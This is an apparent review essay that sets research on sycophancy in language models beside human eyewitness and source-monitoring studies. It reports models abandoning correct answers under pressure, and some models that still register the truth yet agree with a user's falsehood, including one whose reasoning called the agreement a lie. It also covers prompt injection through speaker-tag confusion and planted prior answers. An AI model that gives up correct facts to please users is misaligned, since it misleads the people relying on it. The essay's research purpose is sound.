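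A modest effect at each turn can produce a fall of this size. Claude Haiku changed about 10% of its initially correct answers at each follow-up. If each follow-up independently overturned 10% of the answers that were still correct, about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) would have changed by the seventh. Initially wrong answers changed much more often, up to 50% of the time, but with ten options, many of those changes would have led to another wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had no control in which the user neutrally repeated the question, so repetition may explain some of the decline.

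In *SPINE*, a second language model played a user who was sure of the false claim and wrote a new one-sentence objection after every reply, for up to 25 turns. Tang and colleagues counted a model as giving in only if it stated the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. Another model judged whether this had happened, and a human annotator checked a sample of its verdicts on these questions and agreed with 86% of them.

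| Model (out of 100 questions) | Correct fact missing from first reply | Given in by turn 5 | Given in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

The last two columns include the questions in the first. Excluding those questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had shifted on 63 of 98 (64%) by turn 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91 of 94 (97%). These models corrected nearly every false premise at the start but later abandoned most of their corrections, which a test of yield alone would have missed.

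The *SPINE* figures may overstate how often a model ends a conversation in error, because each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave in. The Arizona researchers saw some models alternate between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which they call "reverberation". *SPINE* would count such a model as failing at its first lapse, even if it would have corrected itself one turn later.

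### Bare doubt, authority, consensus and argument

A user can challenge a model's answer by expressing doubt, naming a different answer, or both. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effects of the two in conversations with small open models about short factual questions. Naming an answer had a large effect whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. Models corrected many mistakes when the user named the right answer, and they gave up many correct answers when the user named a plausible wrong one. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", models also abandoned correct answers but hardly ever corrected wrong ones.

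Similarly, larger models change their answers more often after an explicit false claim than after an expression of doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while stating a false claim changed 15–34%.

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, compared more kinds of pressure, using 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered, they used the next message to ask it to check its work, tell it that someone else favoured a wrong option, or give it a passage supporting a wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five models, including MedGemma, Google's medical model.

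| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.2 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Request to check (average of five wordings) | 84.6 | 92.0 | 84.4 |
| Several colleagues chose a wrong option | 69.0 | 93.0 | 83.2 |
| A senior clinician believes a wrong option | 54.0 | 92.0 | 75.3 |
| An answer checker expects a wrong option | 31.7 | 85.4 | 40.1 |
| Supporting passage, presented as context | 29.9 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
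| Supporting passage, presented as a search result | 13.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 |

The supporting passages lowered accuracy the most in all five models. They halved the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which the clinician and the colleagues had barely affected. Longer passages lowered accuracy more in GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B.

Manczak and colleagues had a language model write these passages to be medically accurate and not contradict the right answer, so they were not planted falsehoods in the strict sense. They misled by presenting only one side, but the right answer stayed the same because the patient in the question did not change.

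The messages differed in wording, so the comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. The message about the clinician included an instruction to "review independently", and the one about the answer checker included a caveat that the checker could be wrong. The passages had no such warning, and one version ended with a question about whether the information changed the model's answer. Claimed consensus had less effect than claimed authority in every model, but the consensus message said that colleagues "initially" chose the wrong option, which hints that they later changed their minds. The results are good evidence that a one-sided argument can succeed where a bare claim of authority fails, but weaker evidence that authority has more effect than consensus.

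The timing of a suggestion may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89.3% when a wrong suggestion was part of the original question and 48.6% when it came after the model's first answer. But Manczak and colleagues took the early suggestions from a previous test with different wording, so they did not isolate the effect of timing.

In *SPINE*, a model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 21.6% for plain disagreement and 20.0% for faulty logic. These rates also cover a separate set of questions about stereotypes. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Its arguments were also only one sentence long, while the medical passages had four to ten sentences, and this difference may explain why faulty logic worked so poorly here.

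### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models hold up better against a single expression of doubt. In one of the 2023 tests, ChatGPT abandoned about two-thirds of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", whereas none of the five requests to check its work lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than about one point. The questions were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found less sycophancy in larger models and in models trained to reason than in others of the same family.

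In *SPINE*, Tang and colleagues put DeepSeek V4 Pro under sustained pressure, using either an older set of fixed objections or a simulated user that adapted to its replies. By turn 5, the model had given in on 20% of the questions with the fixed objections and 50% with the adaptive user. Scripted tests may therefore overstate how well newer models resist pressure. *FIGS* (2026) reports failure rates between 26.2% and 64.4% in multi-turn conversations across eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though some of its scenarios may not have had checkable answers.

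Models' rankings also change from one test to the next. Claude was the most resistant to false details about films and books, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely of the seven models the Arizona researchers tested to reaffirm misinformation. On the medical questions, however, Claude Sonnet 4 lost far more accuracy than the two GPT models. The tests used different versions of Claude and different kinds of pressure, and a company's models can be good at rejecting false details even if they defend their answers poorly.

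In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that a user's disagreement sways some models far more than others. They asked six models to track a number through a series of steps and say whether it ended above a threshold, then replayed each conversation with and without one line in which the user expressed the opposite view. The line raised the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer by about 70 percentage points and the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 by about 46, but had little effect on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

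Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed its answer too, but mainly because it redid the calculation. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed working. Under most of the politely worded challenges, 70–91% did, and the great majority of those replies ended with the correct answer. It gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when the user expressed an opposing view. When its replies showed no working, it switched to the user's answer 98% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 resembles Model C in the invented example, and Haiku 4.5 resembles Model A.

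### Has the model's knowledge changed, or only its answer?

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a false detail can't overwrite what the model learned in training. This rules out the strongest version of Loftus's explanation for models, since it would require such overwriting. Within the conversation, though, the suggestion might still change the answer the model works out, or the model might work out the right answer and give a different one.

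Asking a question again in a fresh chat can at least show which errors the conversation caused. Tran took 81 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked again. A fresh chat corrected none of these errors, so they came from the model itself. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the wording. This doesn't show that the model had known the answers, because it usually copied what the user had written and was also prone to adopting wrong answers.

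The Arizona researchers found that four of the seven models they tested corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This suggests that the right answers were still available to those models, although offering a second chance may itself have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

More direct evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write before they reply. Tang and colleagues found that when a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. In one of Manczak and colleagues' examples, MedGemma 27B correctly calculated that 5 deaths among 125 patients is a fatality rate of 4%, then chose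 25% because the answer checker supposedly expected it.

These cases resemble Polczyk's students who noticed that the text contradicted the video and still gave the text's answer. But the model's earlier replies, which contained the correct fact, were still in its context, so the fact could appear in the reasoning without having much influence on the answer. Written reasoning also doesn't fully show how a model produces a reply.

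In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked inside twelve open models and found that many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to a false statement on its own also respond most strongly when a user states a false belief. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, it agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). The heads seem to make the model less likely to agree with the user's false beliefs, but the model doesn't seem to need them to tell true from false. When Meta updated the training of one of its Llama models, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its former level and the shared heads remained, which suggests that the model's behaviour had changed more than its ability to detect the error.

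Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish true answers from false ones using a model's internal activity, and applied it at different points in a conversation. In one conversation, the model played a role in which it described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that it classified false answers as true, but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

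The two results may be compatible. Pandey's prompts stated a single false belief, which gives the model little reason to treat anything else differently. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a role to play over several turns, and they suggest that its internal activity adapts to that role. The effect was much weaker when they gave the model a story clearly presented as science fiction. A long argument about an ordinary fact falls between these cases, and the model may keep registering the error for some time before the conversation changes how it represents the fact.

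It is also unclear what such probes measure. Tran trained one to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it unchanged to the rest of the conversation. Its reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, as a measure of truth should, but it also rose when the model stuck to a wrong one. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model was keeping. This pattern did not appear reliably in most of the other models Tran tested.

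## Does a model build on answers it was pushed into giving?

Once a model gives in to a user's false claim, its agreement becomes part of the context for every later reply. The *SPINE* conversations stopped at that point, so they can't show whether the model would then answer other questions as if the claim were true. Psychologists have studied this problem in humans since the 1990s by making witnesses invent answers and later testing what they remember.

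### When a witness has to invent an answer

In 1998 Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and college students a nine-minute film clip that included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a quarrel. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, including about things that had not happened in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the control group answered only when certain. A week later, participants reported whether they had talked about various details in the interview and whether they had seen them in the clip.

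Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues recount in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023) that people in the first group claimed to have seen details in the clip that they had invented and only talked about. The effect was considerably smaller in students than in children aged six to ten. A later experiment found it in children aged six to eight but not in older children or students.

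The usual explanation is a source-monitoring error. To invent an answer, a person has to imagine the scene, and the imagined scene may later feel like something she saw.

In 2001 Zaragoza and colleagues tested what happens when an interviewer confirms an answer that a participant was forced to guess. The interviewer either said that the guess was correct or just repeated it and said "O.K." A week later, participants who had heard the confirmation had more false memories. They were also more confident in them and more likely to repeat the same detail on a later test. The confirmation added no new detail. It gave participants a reason to believe that their guesses were true, but not to report having seen what they guessed.

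People can also come to remember whole events they invented. In a 2008 experiment by Chrobak and Zaragoza, participants saw a camp counsellor lose her balance, fall and knock food off a table. The interviewer told them that a prank had caused the fall and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how. Participants had few false memories after one week, but after eight weeks they claimed to have seen the invented events nearly 50% of the time. The first test used recognition and the second used recall, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, because misinformation usually affects recognition more. Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that people absorb an invention more easily when it explains something they really saw, as the prank explained the fall.

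Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, combined the laboratory experiments and confirmed that forced answers can lead to false memories, but found that voluntary inventions led to more. In experiments by Pezdek and colleagues, for example, people watched a video of a carjacking and were asked what logo was on the suspect's shirt, which had none. Some had to answer, while others could say "I don't know". Those who chose to answer were more likely than those who had to answer to repeat the same answer later. This suggests that pressure isn't necessary for the effect. It doesn't show that pressure protects anyone, because those who chose to answer may have been the people to whom the answer already seemed right.

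Riesthuis and colleagues also warn that the question itself may be the misinformation. Asking which logo was on the shirt presupposes a logo, just as Loftus's question presupposed a barn. A control group that hears the same question without having to guess can separate the question's influence from that of the invented answer. But the effect appeared mainly in experiments that compared conditions within the same people rather than between separate groups, so it is still uncertain how much the invented answer contributes.

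### When someone else changes the answer

An experimenter can also record a false answer for a witness without making the witness invent it. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping, then gave them a questionnaire on which they marked along a line how far they agreed with each of 20 statements, such as that the older man wore glasses. While one experimenter kept the participant busy, another used stickers hidden in the questionnaire to change three of the answers. The first experimenter then asked the participant to justify the altered answers as if the participant had given them.

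Participants corrected 61% of the 161 alterations, typically because they thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. They accepted the other 39%. Only eight people suspected that someone had changed their answers. On a final questionnaire, the remaining participants moved towards the alteration on 68% of the statements where they had accepted it, but changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

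This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people probably accepted alterations most readily where their memory was weakest, and they might have changed those answers anyway. The sample sizes in Stille and colleagues' report imply that their main analysis covered 92 altered answers, of which participants had accepted 40. About 28 of those 40 later changed, which is 30% of all the altered answers, compared with 19% of the unaltered ones. This difference is much smaller than it first appears, although 30% is a minimum because it assumes that no corrected answer changed. Participants also completed the final questionnaire immediately afterward, so some may just have wanted to be consistent with what they had said minutes earlier.

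Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Stille and colleagues describe, Cochran and colleagues falsely told witnesses that they had picked a different suspect from a photo line-up. Of those who didn't notice, 54% later changed their choice, and 57% of these changes were to the suspect they had been told they picked. In experiments by Sagana and colleagues with filmed crimes, participants accepted at most 6% of such switches, and the switches had no effect on whom they picked a day later.

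In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a similar deception on language models. Fifteen models read pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. In a related experiment, Wu showed 50 people the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed the switch 91% of the time.

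The models had an advantage because their first answer was still in the context, but some used it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 accepted Wu's false statement 1.5% of the time when its first answer included an explanation and 51.7% of the time when it gave only the choice, even though the choice alone contradicted the statement just as plainly. Three other models also accepted the statement significantly more often without the explanation, while six rejected it nearly every time in both versions.

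A correct record also did little to protect the models against pressure. In another condition, Wu named the model's real choice but pressed it to change its answer. The median model did so 91% of the time. So models don't simply stick to what they said before, and a user's open objection can often outweigh the earlier answer.

### A fixed answer and a different question

Stille and colleagues replaced witnesses' original answers, whereas Wu left the original answer in place. To replace a model's answer, an experimenter has to write a different one into the transcript, as Armstrong does in the experiment on self-commitment.

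The experiment covers 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, each with six yes/no questions. Any of the six can come first and any of the other five second, so there are 30 ordered pairs for each subject and 3,600 in total. In the main version, the conversation opens with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. The 22 models tested have between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters.

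Suppose that the log-odds of Yes on the second question are 1.2 after a fixed Yes and −0.3 after a fixed No. The coupling is then

κ = 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5.

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts log-odds ℓ into a probability. In this invented example, the model answers Yes to the second question about 77% of the time after a fixed Yes and about 43% of the time after a fixed No, so changing that one word reverses which answer is more likely.

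The same coupling can also leave the probabilities almost unchanged. If the log-odds were 6 and 4.5, κ would still be 1.5, but the probabilities would be 99.8% and 98.9%. Many of Armstrong's pairs were closer to this case. In about two-thirds of the pairs from the instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. The average change in the probability of Yes was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

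In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a fixed Yes lowered the chance of a Yes to the next question more often than it raised it (fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling). This can be reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But all the models answered the same questions, and the share of pairs with a positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100%, so the meaning of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

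The coupling also depends on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling in 12% of pairs when it answered as a survey respondent and in 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. A survey role gives the model a reason to take the first answer into account, since that answer is information about the person it is playing, so some of the coupling in the main experiment may be sensible role-play rather than contamination. An assistant has less reason to use the first answer, because a planted Yes about whether chess is a sport is weak evidence of how tiring chess is to play.

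### One internal signal with different effects

To find out how the first answer has its effect, Armstrong recorded each model's internal activity at the fixed answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction that distinguishes the two answers. Coupling between two questions tended to be higher when their directions were more similar. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model, for subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose where in the network to look.

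Averaging these directions gives the single direction whose removal left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%, so the result isn't just a consequence of disturbing the network. However, the direction also seems to carry part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. Removing it reversed about a third of Qwen3-4B's answers to questions asked on their own, even in a version of the procedure that did little damage to the model's general abilities.

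Models respond differently to this direction in their later processing. Armstrong added a fixed amount of it, towards Yes, before the second answer. In three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, this pushed the second answer towards No on 0–21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, it did so on 14–49%, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 96%. Knowing that a model answered Yes is therefore not enough to predict which way its next answer will move, even though the signal inside the model is similar.

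Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. If no hidden reasoning stays in the context, the same text affects the next reply in the same way whoever wrote it. But an inserted answer may be one the model would almost never give. And when a user pressures a model into an answer, the context also contains the argument that produced it. The experiment left out that argument, so it measured only the effect of the answer.

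### The effect of calling an answer the model's own

If an answer's place in the transcript matters, who it is attributed to might matter too. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale between two options. After finding each model's preferred position on the scale, they presented the dilemma again and added a different position, which they labelled as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave the added position a higher probability than its original choice.

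| Planted position committed the model (%) | Called the model's own | Called the user's | Called another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 |

The position and the dilemma were the same in all three columns, so the difference comes from the label. The effect was much weaker in the other five models, which Wang and Koch class as newer. When a position was labelled as the model's own, GPT-5.4 committed to it only 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max 42%. All five still committed more often to an answer labelled as their own than to one labelled as another AI's, but the difference was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4.

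Much of the effect depended on the word "your". On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o committed 80.6% of the time when the prompt said "Note that your previous answer was" followed by a position. Without "your" the rate fell to 13.3%, and without "Note that" it fell to 24.2%. GPT-4o's high rate evidently depended on both, but across the four models tested, only removing "your" had a statistically significant effect.

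These models were falsely told that they had given an earlier answer, and they had no transcript to check. They were therefore less able to detect the falsehood than the models in Wu's experiment, most of which rejected such statements when the real answer was available. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed correct answer, so staying consistent with a supposed earlier answer is less likely to make the model clearly wrong than it would be on a sum or a factual question.

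*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a similar difference. Models that could see their own earlier answer tended to stick to it, but this tendency was much weaker when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. Together, the two experiments suggest that models give extra weight to a view because it appears to be their own.

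Wang and Koch then gave the committed models an argument for their original preference. GPT-4o still chose the planted position in 26% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%. They compare this to people defending a commitment. But the second prompt was a separate request that repeated the planted position and its label, so the test measures how well the label holds up against a counterargument. It cannot show whether an earlier commitment lasts without being repeated.

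### Wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers

In a long task, a model builds on dozens of its own answers. Even if no error affects later steps, a model with a 1% chance of error at each step would get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a cascade, each mistake also raises the chance of another, so the error rate grows during the task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for cascades with a simple adding task. The model is given a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

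To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer context, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's previous answers. Some histories were entirely correct, and others contained a chosen proportion of wrong totals. They measured accuracy at turn 100. An earlier wrong total would make every later total wrong, so they checked only whether the model added the right number to the previous total.

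Accuracy fell somewhat even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The largest models showed almost no decline due to length but still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. This is stronger evidence for a cascade than a rising error rate in ordinary use would be, because the histories had the same format and differed only in their errors.

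One possible explanation is that a model learns from examples in its context. If a user supplies several solved problems, the model copies their method, which is usually helpful. A history of its own wrong sums may work like a set of bad examples. The model could continue the pattern without believing the wrong totals or trying to defend them.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success on the task weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns made the model approach each turn afresh. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning in models without this training did not prevent the effect, and neither did asking the model to check itself.

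Models now commonly reason before they reply, so current ones may be less prone to this kind of cascade than the 2025 results for direct answers suggest. But they may still depend on earlier answers in other ways. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it replies, accepted more than half of Wu's false statements about its choices when the transcript didn't explain those choices.

Evidence from models that carry out long tasks with software tools is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, in which one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-point increase in departures at the next call. Mistakes may be cascading, but a different next call may also be the correct response to the first departure.

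### How close is this to forced confabulation?

The planted answers in these experiments resemble forced confabulations in form. Someone else puts a false answer on the record as the speaker's own, and later answers change. Witnesses, though, develop a false memory of an event. In the adding task, the dictionary with the correct numbers stayed in the context throughout. Armstrong's questions weren't about an event, so there was no memory for the planted answer to replace.

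The timing also differs. Memories of whole invented events became common only after weeks, presumably as witnesses forgot where the details had come from, whereas a model's next answer can shift while the full record is still available.

A closer test would give a model a written account of a carjacking that mentions no logo, ask what logo was on the suspect's shirt and insist on an answer. Some turns later, the user would ask whether the account mentions a logo. In one control conversation, the model would be free to say that it doesn't know, which would show how much of the error came from the question's presupposition. In another, the user would supply the same logo, which would show whether it matters that the model invented the logo itself. If the witness findings apply to models, telling the model that its invented logo was correct should produce more errors than a neutral "O.K."

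## Can a model keep track of who said what?

A model can treat a detail it invented differently from one the user supplied only if its processing distinguishes the two. The transcript distinguishes them with tags that mark where each speaker's message begins. Human memory has no such tags, and psychologists have described in detail how people work out who said what without them.

### How people infer where a memory came from

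In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the source-monitoring framework. In this framework, people infer where a memory came from by its qualities, because memories do not carry labels naming their source. A memory of something seen usually includes colours, shapes and a sense of time and place. A memory of something imagined tends to have fewer of these details and more traces of the mental effort that produced it. Most of these inferences are quick and automatic, but people can also reason about the source, for example by realizing that they could not have read the front of a man's shirt from behind him.

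This method fails when a memory has qualities typical of a different source. A witness who reads that two cars "smashed" may picture broken glass so vividly that the image later feels like part of the film. Details that come to mind easily are especially likely to be mistaken this way, because the witness remembers little effort in imagining them.

Reality monitoring is the part of this ability that separates what a person perceived from what she imagined. In a common test, people read some word pairs in full and complete others by thinking of the second word themselves. Later they try to say which second words they thought of themselves. They usually do much better than chance but make many mistakes, and they often believe they read a word they had only imagined.

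### The word-pair test with models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave this test to six open models, using word pairs from an earlier human study. The model had to copy the second word of each pair, or make one up if it was blank, and then classify the word as "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).

When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. A model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and most of the models did lean towards that answer. Their accuracy on supplied words varied much more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got 94–100% right, while the smallest Gemma model got only 48% in one version. Many of the errors began earlier, when a model failed to copy the supplied word and wrote a different one. The question then no longer made sense, and "internal" was a reasonable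 answer.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Each question gave the first word of a pair and asked whether the second had been supplied or made up. Every model did this with and without feedback on whether its previous response was right.

| Correct answers after a delay (%) | Own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
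|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5 | 76.3 | 57.4 |
| With feedback | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

The questions were split evenly between the two kinds of word, so guessing would have scored 50% on average. Without feedback, the models did only slightly better than chance. They scored high on supplied words mostly because they tended to answer "external".

A standard measure called d′ separates such a preference from a real ability to tell the sources apart:

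d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of its own words that a model calls "internal", F is the share of supplied words it calls "internal", and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that answers "internal" for 25% of both kinds is right about 25% of its own words and 75% of supplied words, but its d′ is zero. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to zero, but Llama 3.3 had about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

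Ranjan and colleagues see the advantage for supplied words as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items carry richer detail. The d′ values make this interpretation doubtful for most of the models. If these models had encoded supplied words in richer detail, they should have been able to distinguish them from words they had generated. Like people, the models are biased towards answering "external", but the cause could be different.

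Feedback removed the difference between the two scores without raising the average, and its effects varied greatly between models. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to about 2.3, but it began to give higher confidence ratings to its wrong answers on average. The smallest Gemma model's d′ fell to about −0.95, meaning it labelled supplied words as its own more often than it did the words it had made up. A model with no information about the source would score near zero, so this one evidently had some but used it in reverse. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words.

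These results are a weak guide to the best current models. All six models were open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, and they answered in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at the software's default setting and do not report whether every conversation fit, so the early pairs may have dropped out where the models could not look them up. For any pair still in the context, the transcript contained the exact answer, since it showed either a blank or a supplied word beside the pair's first word.

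### Speaker tags and speaking styles

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one stream of text, with tags that mark the user's messages, the model's replies, its reasoning and any results from tools such as web search. In ordinary conversations, the style of the text matches its tag, because users ask questions in user messages and models write "The user wants..." in their reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, therefore had to separate the tags from style to find out how closely a model's internal activity follows the tags.

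Researchers took ordinary passages from the web and placed each one in turn inside the tags that mark system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its replies and tool results. They then trained a probe to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could not rely on their wording and had to learn how the tags themselves affected the model's activity.

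Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. In that last case, it gave only a 2% probability that the passages came from the user. The probe had never learned anything about style, yet writing that sounded like reasoning had the same effect on the model's activity as a reasoning tag.

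The result was similar in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, tested on 200 real conversations. When users' messages appeared inside tool tags, the probe still assigned a probability of 76–88% to the user and at most 20% to the tool. The probe also assigned text a lower probability of being system instructions the later it came in the stream, and inserting another system tag did not change this.

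This resembles how people monitor sources, since the qualities of the text seem to matter more than its label. But the probe was trained on web passages, which don't read much like chat messages. It measures whether a speaker's style and tags shift the model's activity in the same direction. Even when they do, the model may not treat the text as that speaker's in every respect. The probe's readings did predict how models behaved in security tests, so the overlap between style and tags has some practical effect.

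### How a model marks text as its own

If style is such a strong cue, a fair test of the tags needs text with little distinctive style. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used 150 short, neutral descriptions that contained no "I", "you" or instructions. They presented each text as the model's own message, as the user's and as a system message, then compared the model's internal activity across the three. They counted a model as marking its own messages if, in at least one of its later layers, the activity for that version was distinct from the activity for the other two for at least 80% of the texts in a test set.

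Of 25 open models, 13 had such a mark. When asked who wrote the message, seven models could recognize their own, and all seven were among the 13. If marking and recognition were unrelated, this would happen with a probability of

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) ≈ 0.004,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The other six models with a mark did not use it to answer the question.

A model counted as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for anyone else's. Some models far exceeded this modest standard. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

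Li and colleagues also edited the mark. In six of the models, they found the eight directions of internal activity in each layer that best separated the model's own messages from the user's. Giving the model's own message the user's values along these directions reduced its "you" answers to at most 7%. The reverse edit made the models attribute some of the user's messages to themselves, at rates that varied widely. The models could still give the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply disrupted their processing.

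A number-guessing game tested whether the mark had any effect when nobody asked about authorship. One message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user did. Three of the edited models played well enough to be tested under both sets of instructions, and a fourth under only one set. In all four, editing the mark shifted the model's role in the expected direction.

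A model's ability to recognize its own messages may depend partly on formatting that an application could easily drop. Qwen3.8's software normally places an empty reasoning block before each of the model's earlier replies. When Li and colleagues left this block out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 79% to 10%. When it reasoned first, it still identified 63% of them as its own.

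Ye and colleagues also tested two of the models in this experiment, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models recognized neutral messages as their own from the tags, but their internal activity followed style when style and tags disagreed. The simplest explanation is that these models use both cues, and a strong style outweighs the tag.

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, found that the ordinary separation between messages is another cue. Two copies of the same small model each read a card that assigned them a different priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. Xu then let one copy read the other's key-value cache, the stored results of processing its card, as if they lay at the same positions as its own. The receiving copy always reported a surcharge mentioned only on its partner's card, so it could use the information in the cache. But when asked which priority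 it had started with, it gave its partner's in about 49% of answers, even though the partner's card named its owner. It never made this mistake when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

Placing the cache in front of the receiver's own text reduced these errors to 5% in Qwen3-4B but only to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models then attributed the partner's priority to the partner less often than before, so the change did not make them better at tracking whose priority was whose. Few chat assistants share caches in this way, and a normal transcript gives every message its own position. Still, the experiment shows that a model can take in a fact without keeping track of whose it is.

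### A missing label and a neglected one

A witness should confuse sources more often as time passes, because the details that could identify the source fade. In a model's context, the tags that identify each speaker last as long as the messages do, so if the model confuses sources, the tag had too little influence on its answer.

The models without a mark are the clearest evidence that having labels and time to consult them is not enough. Eight of these models could reason before answering, with every tag still in the context, yet they identified at most 8% of their own messages as their own.

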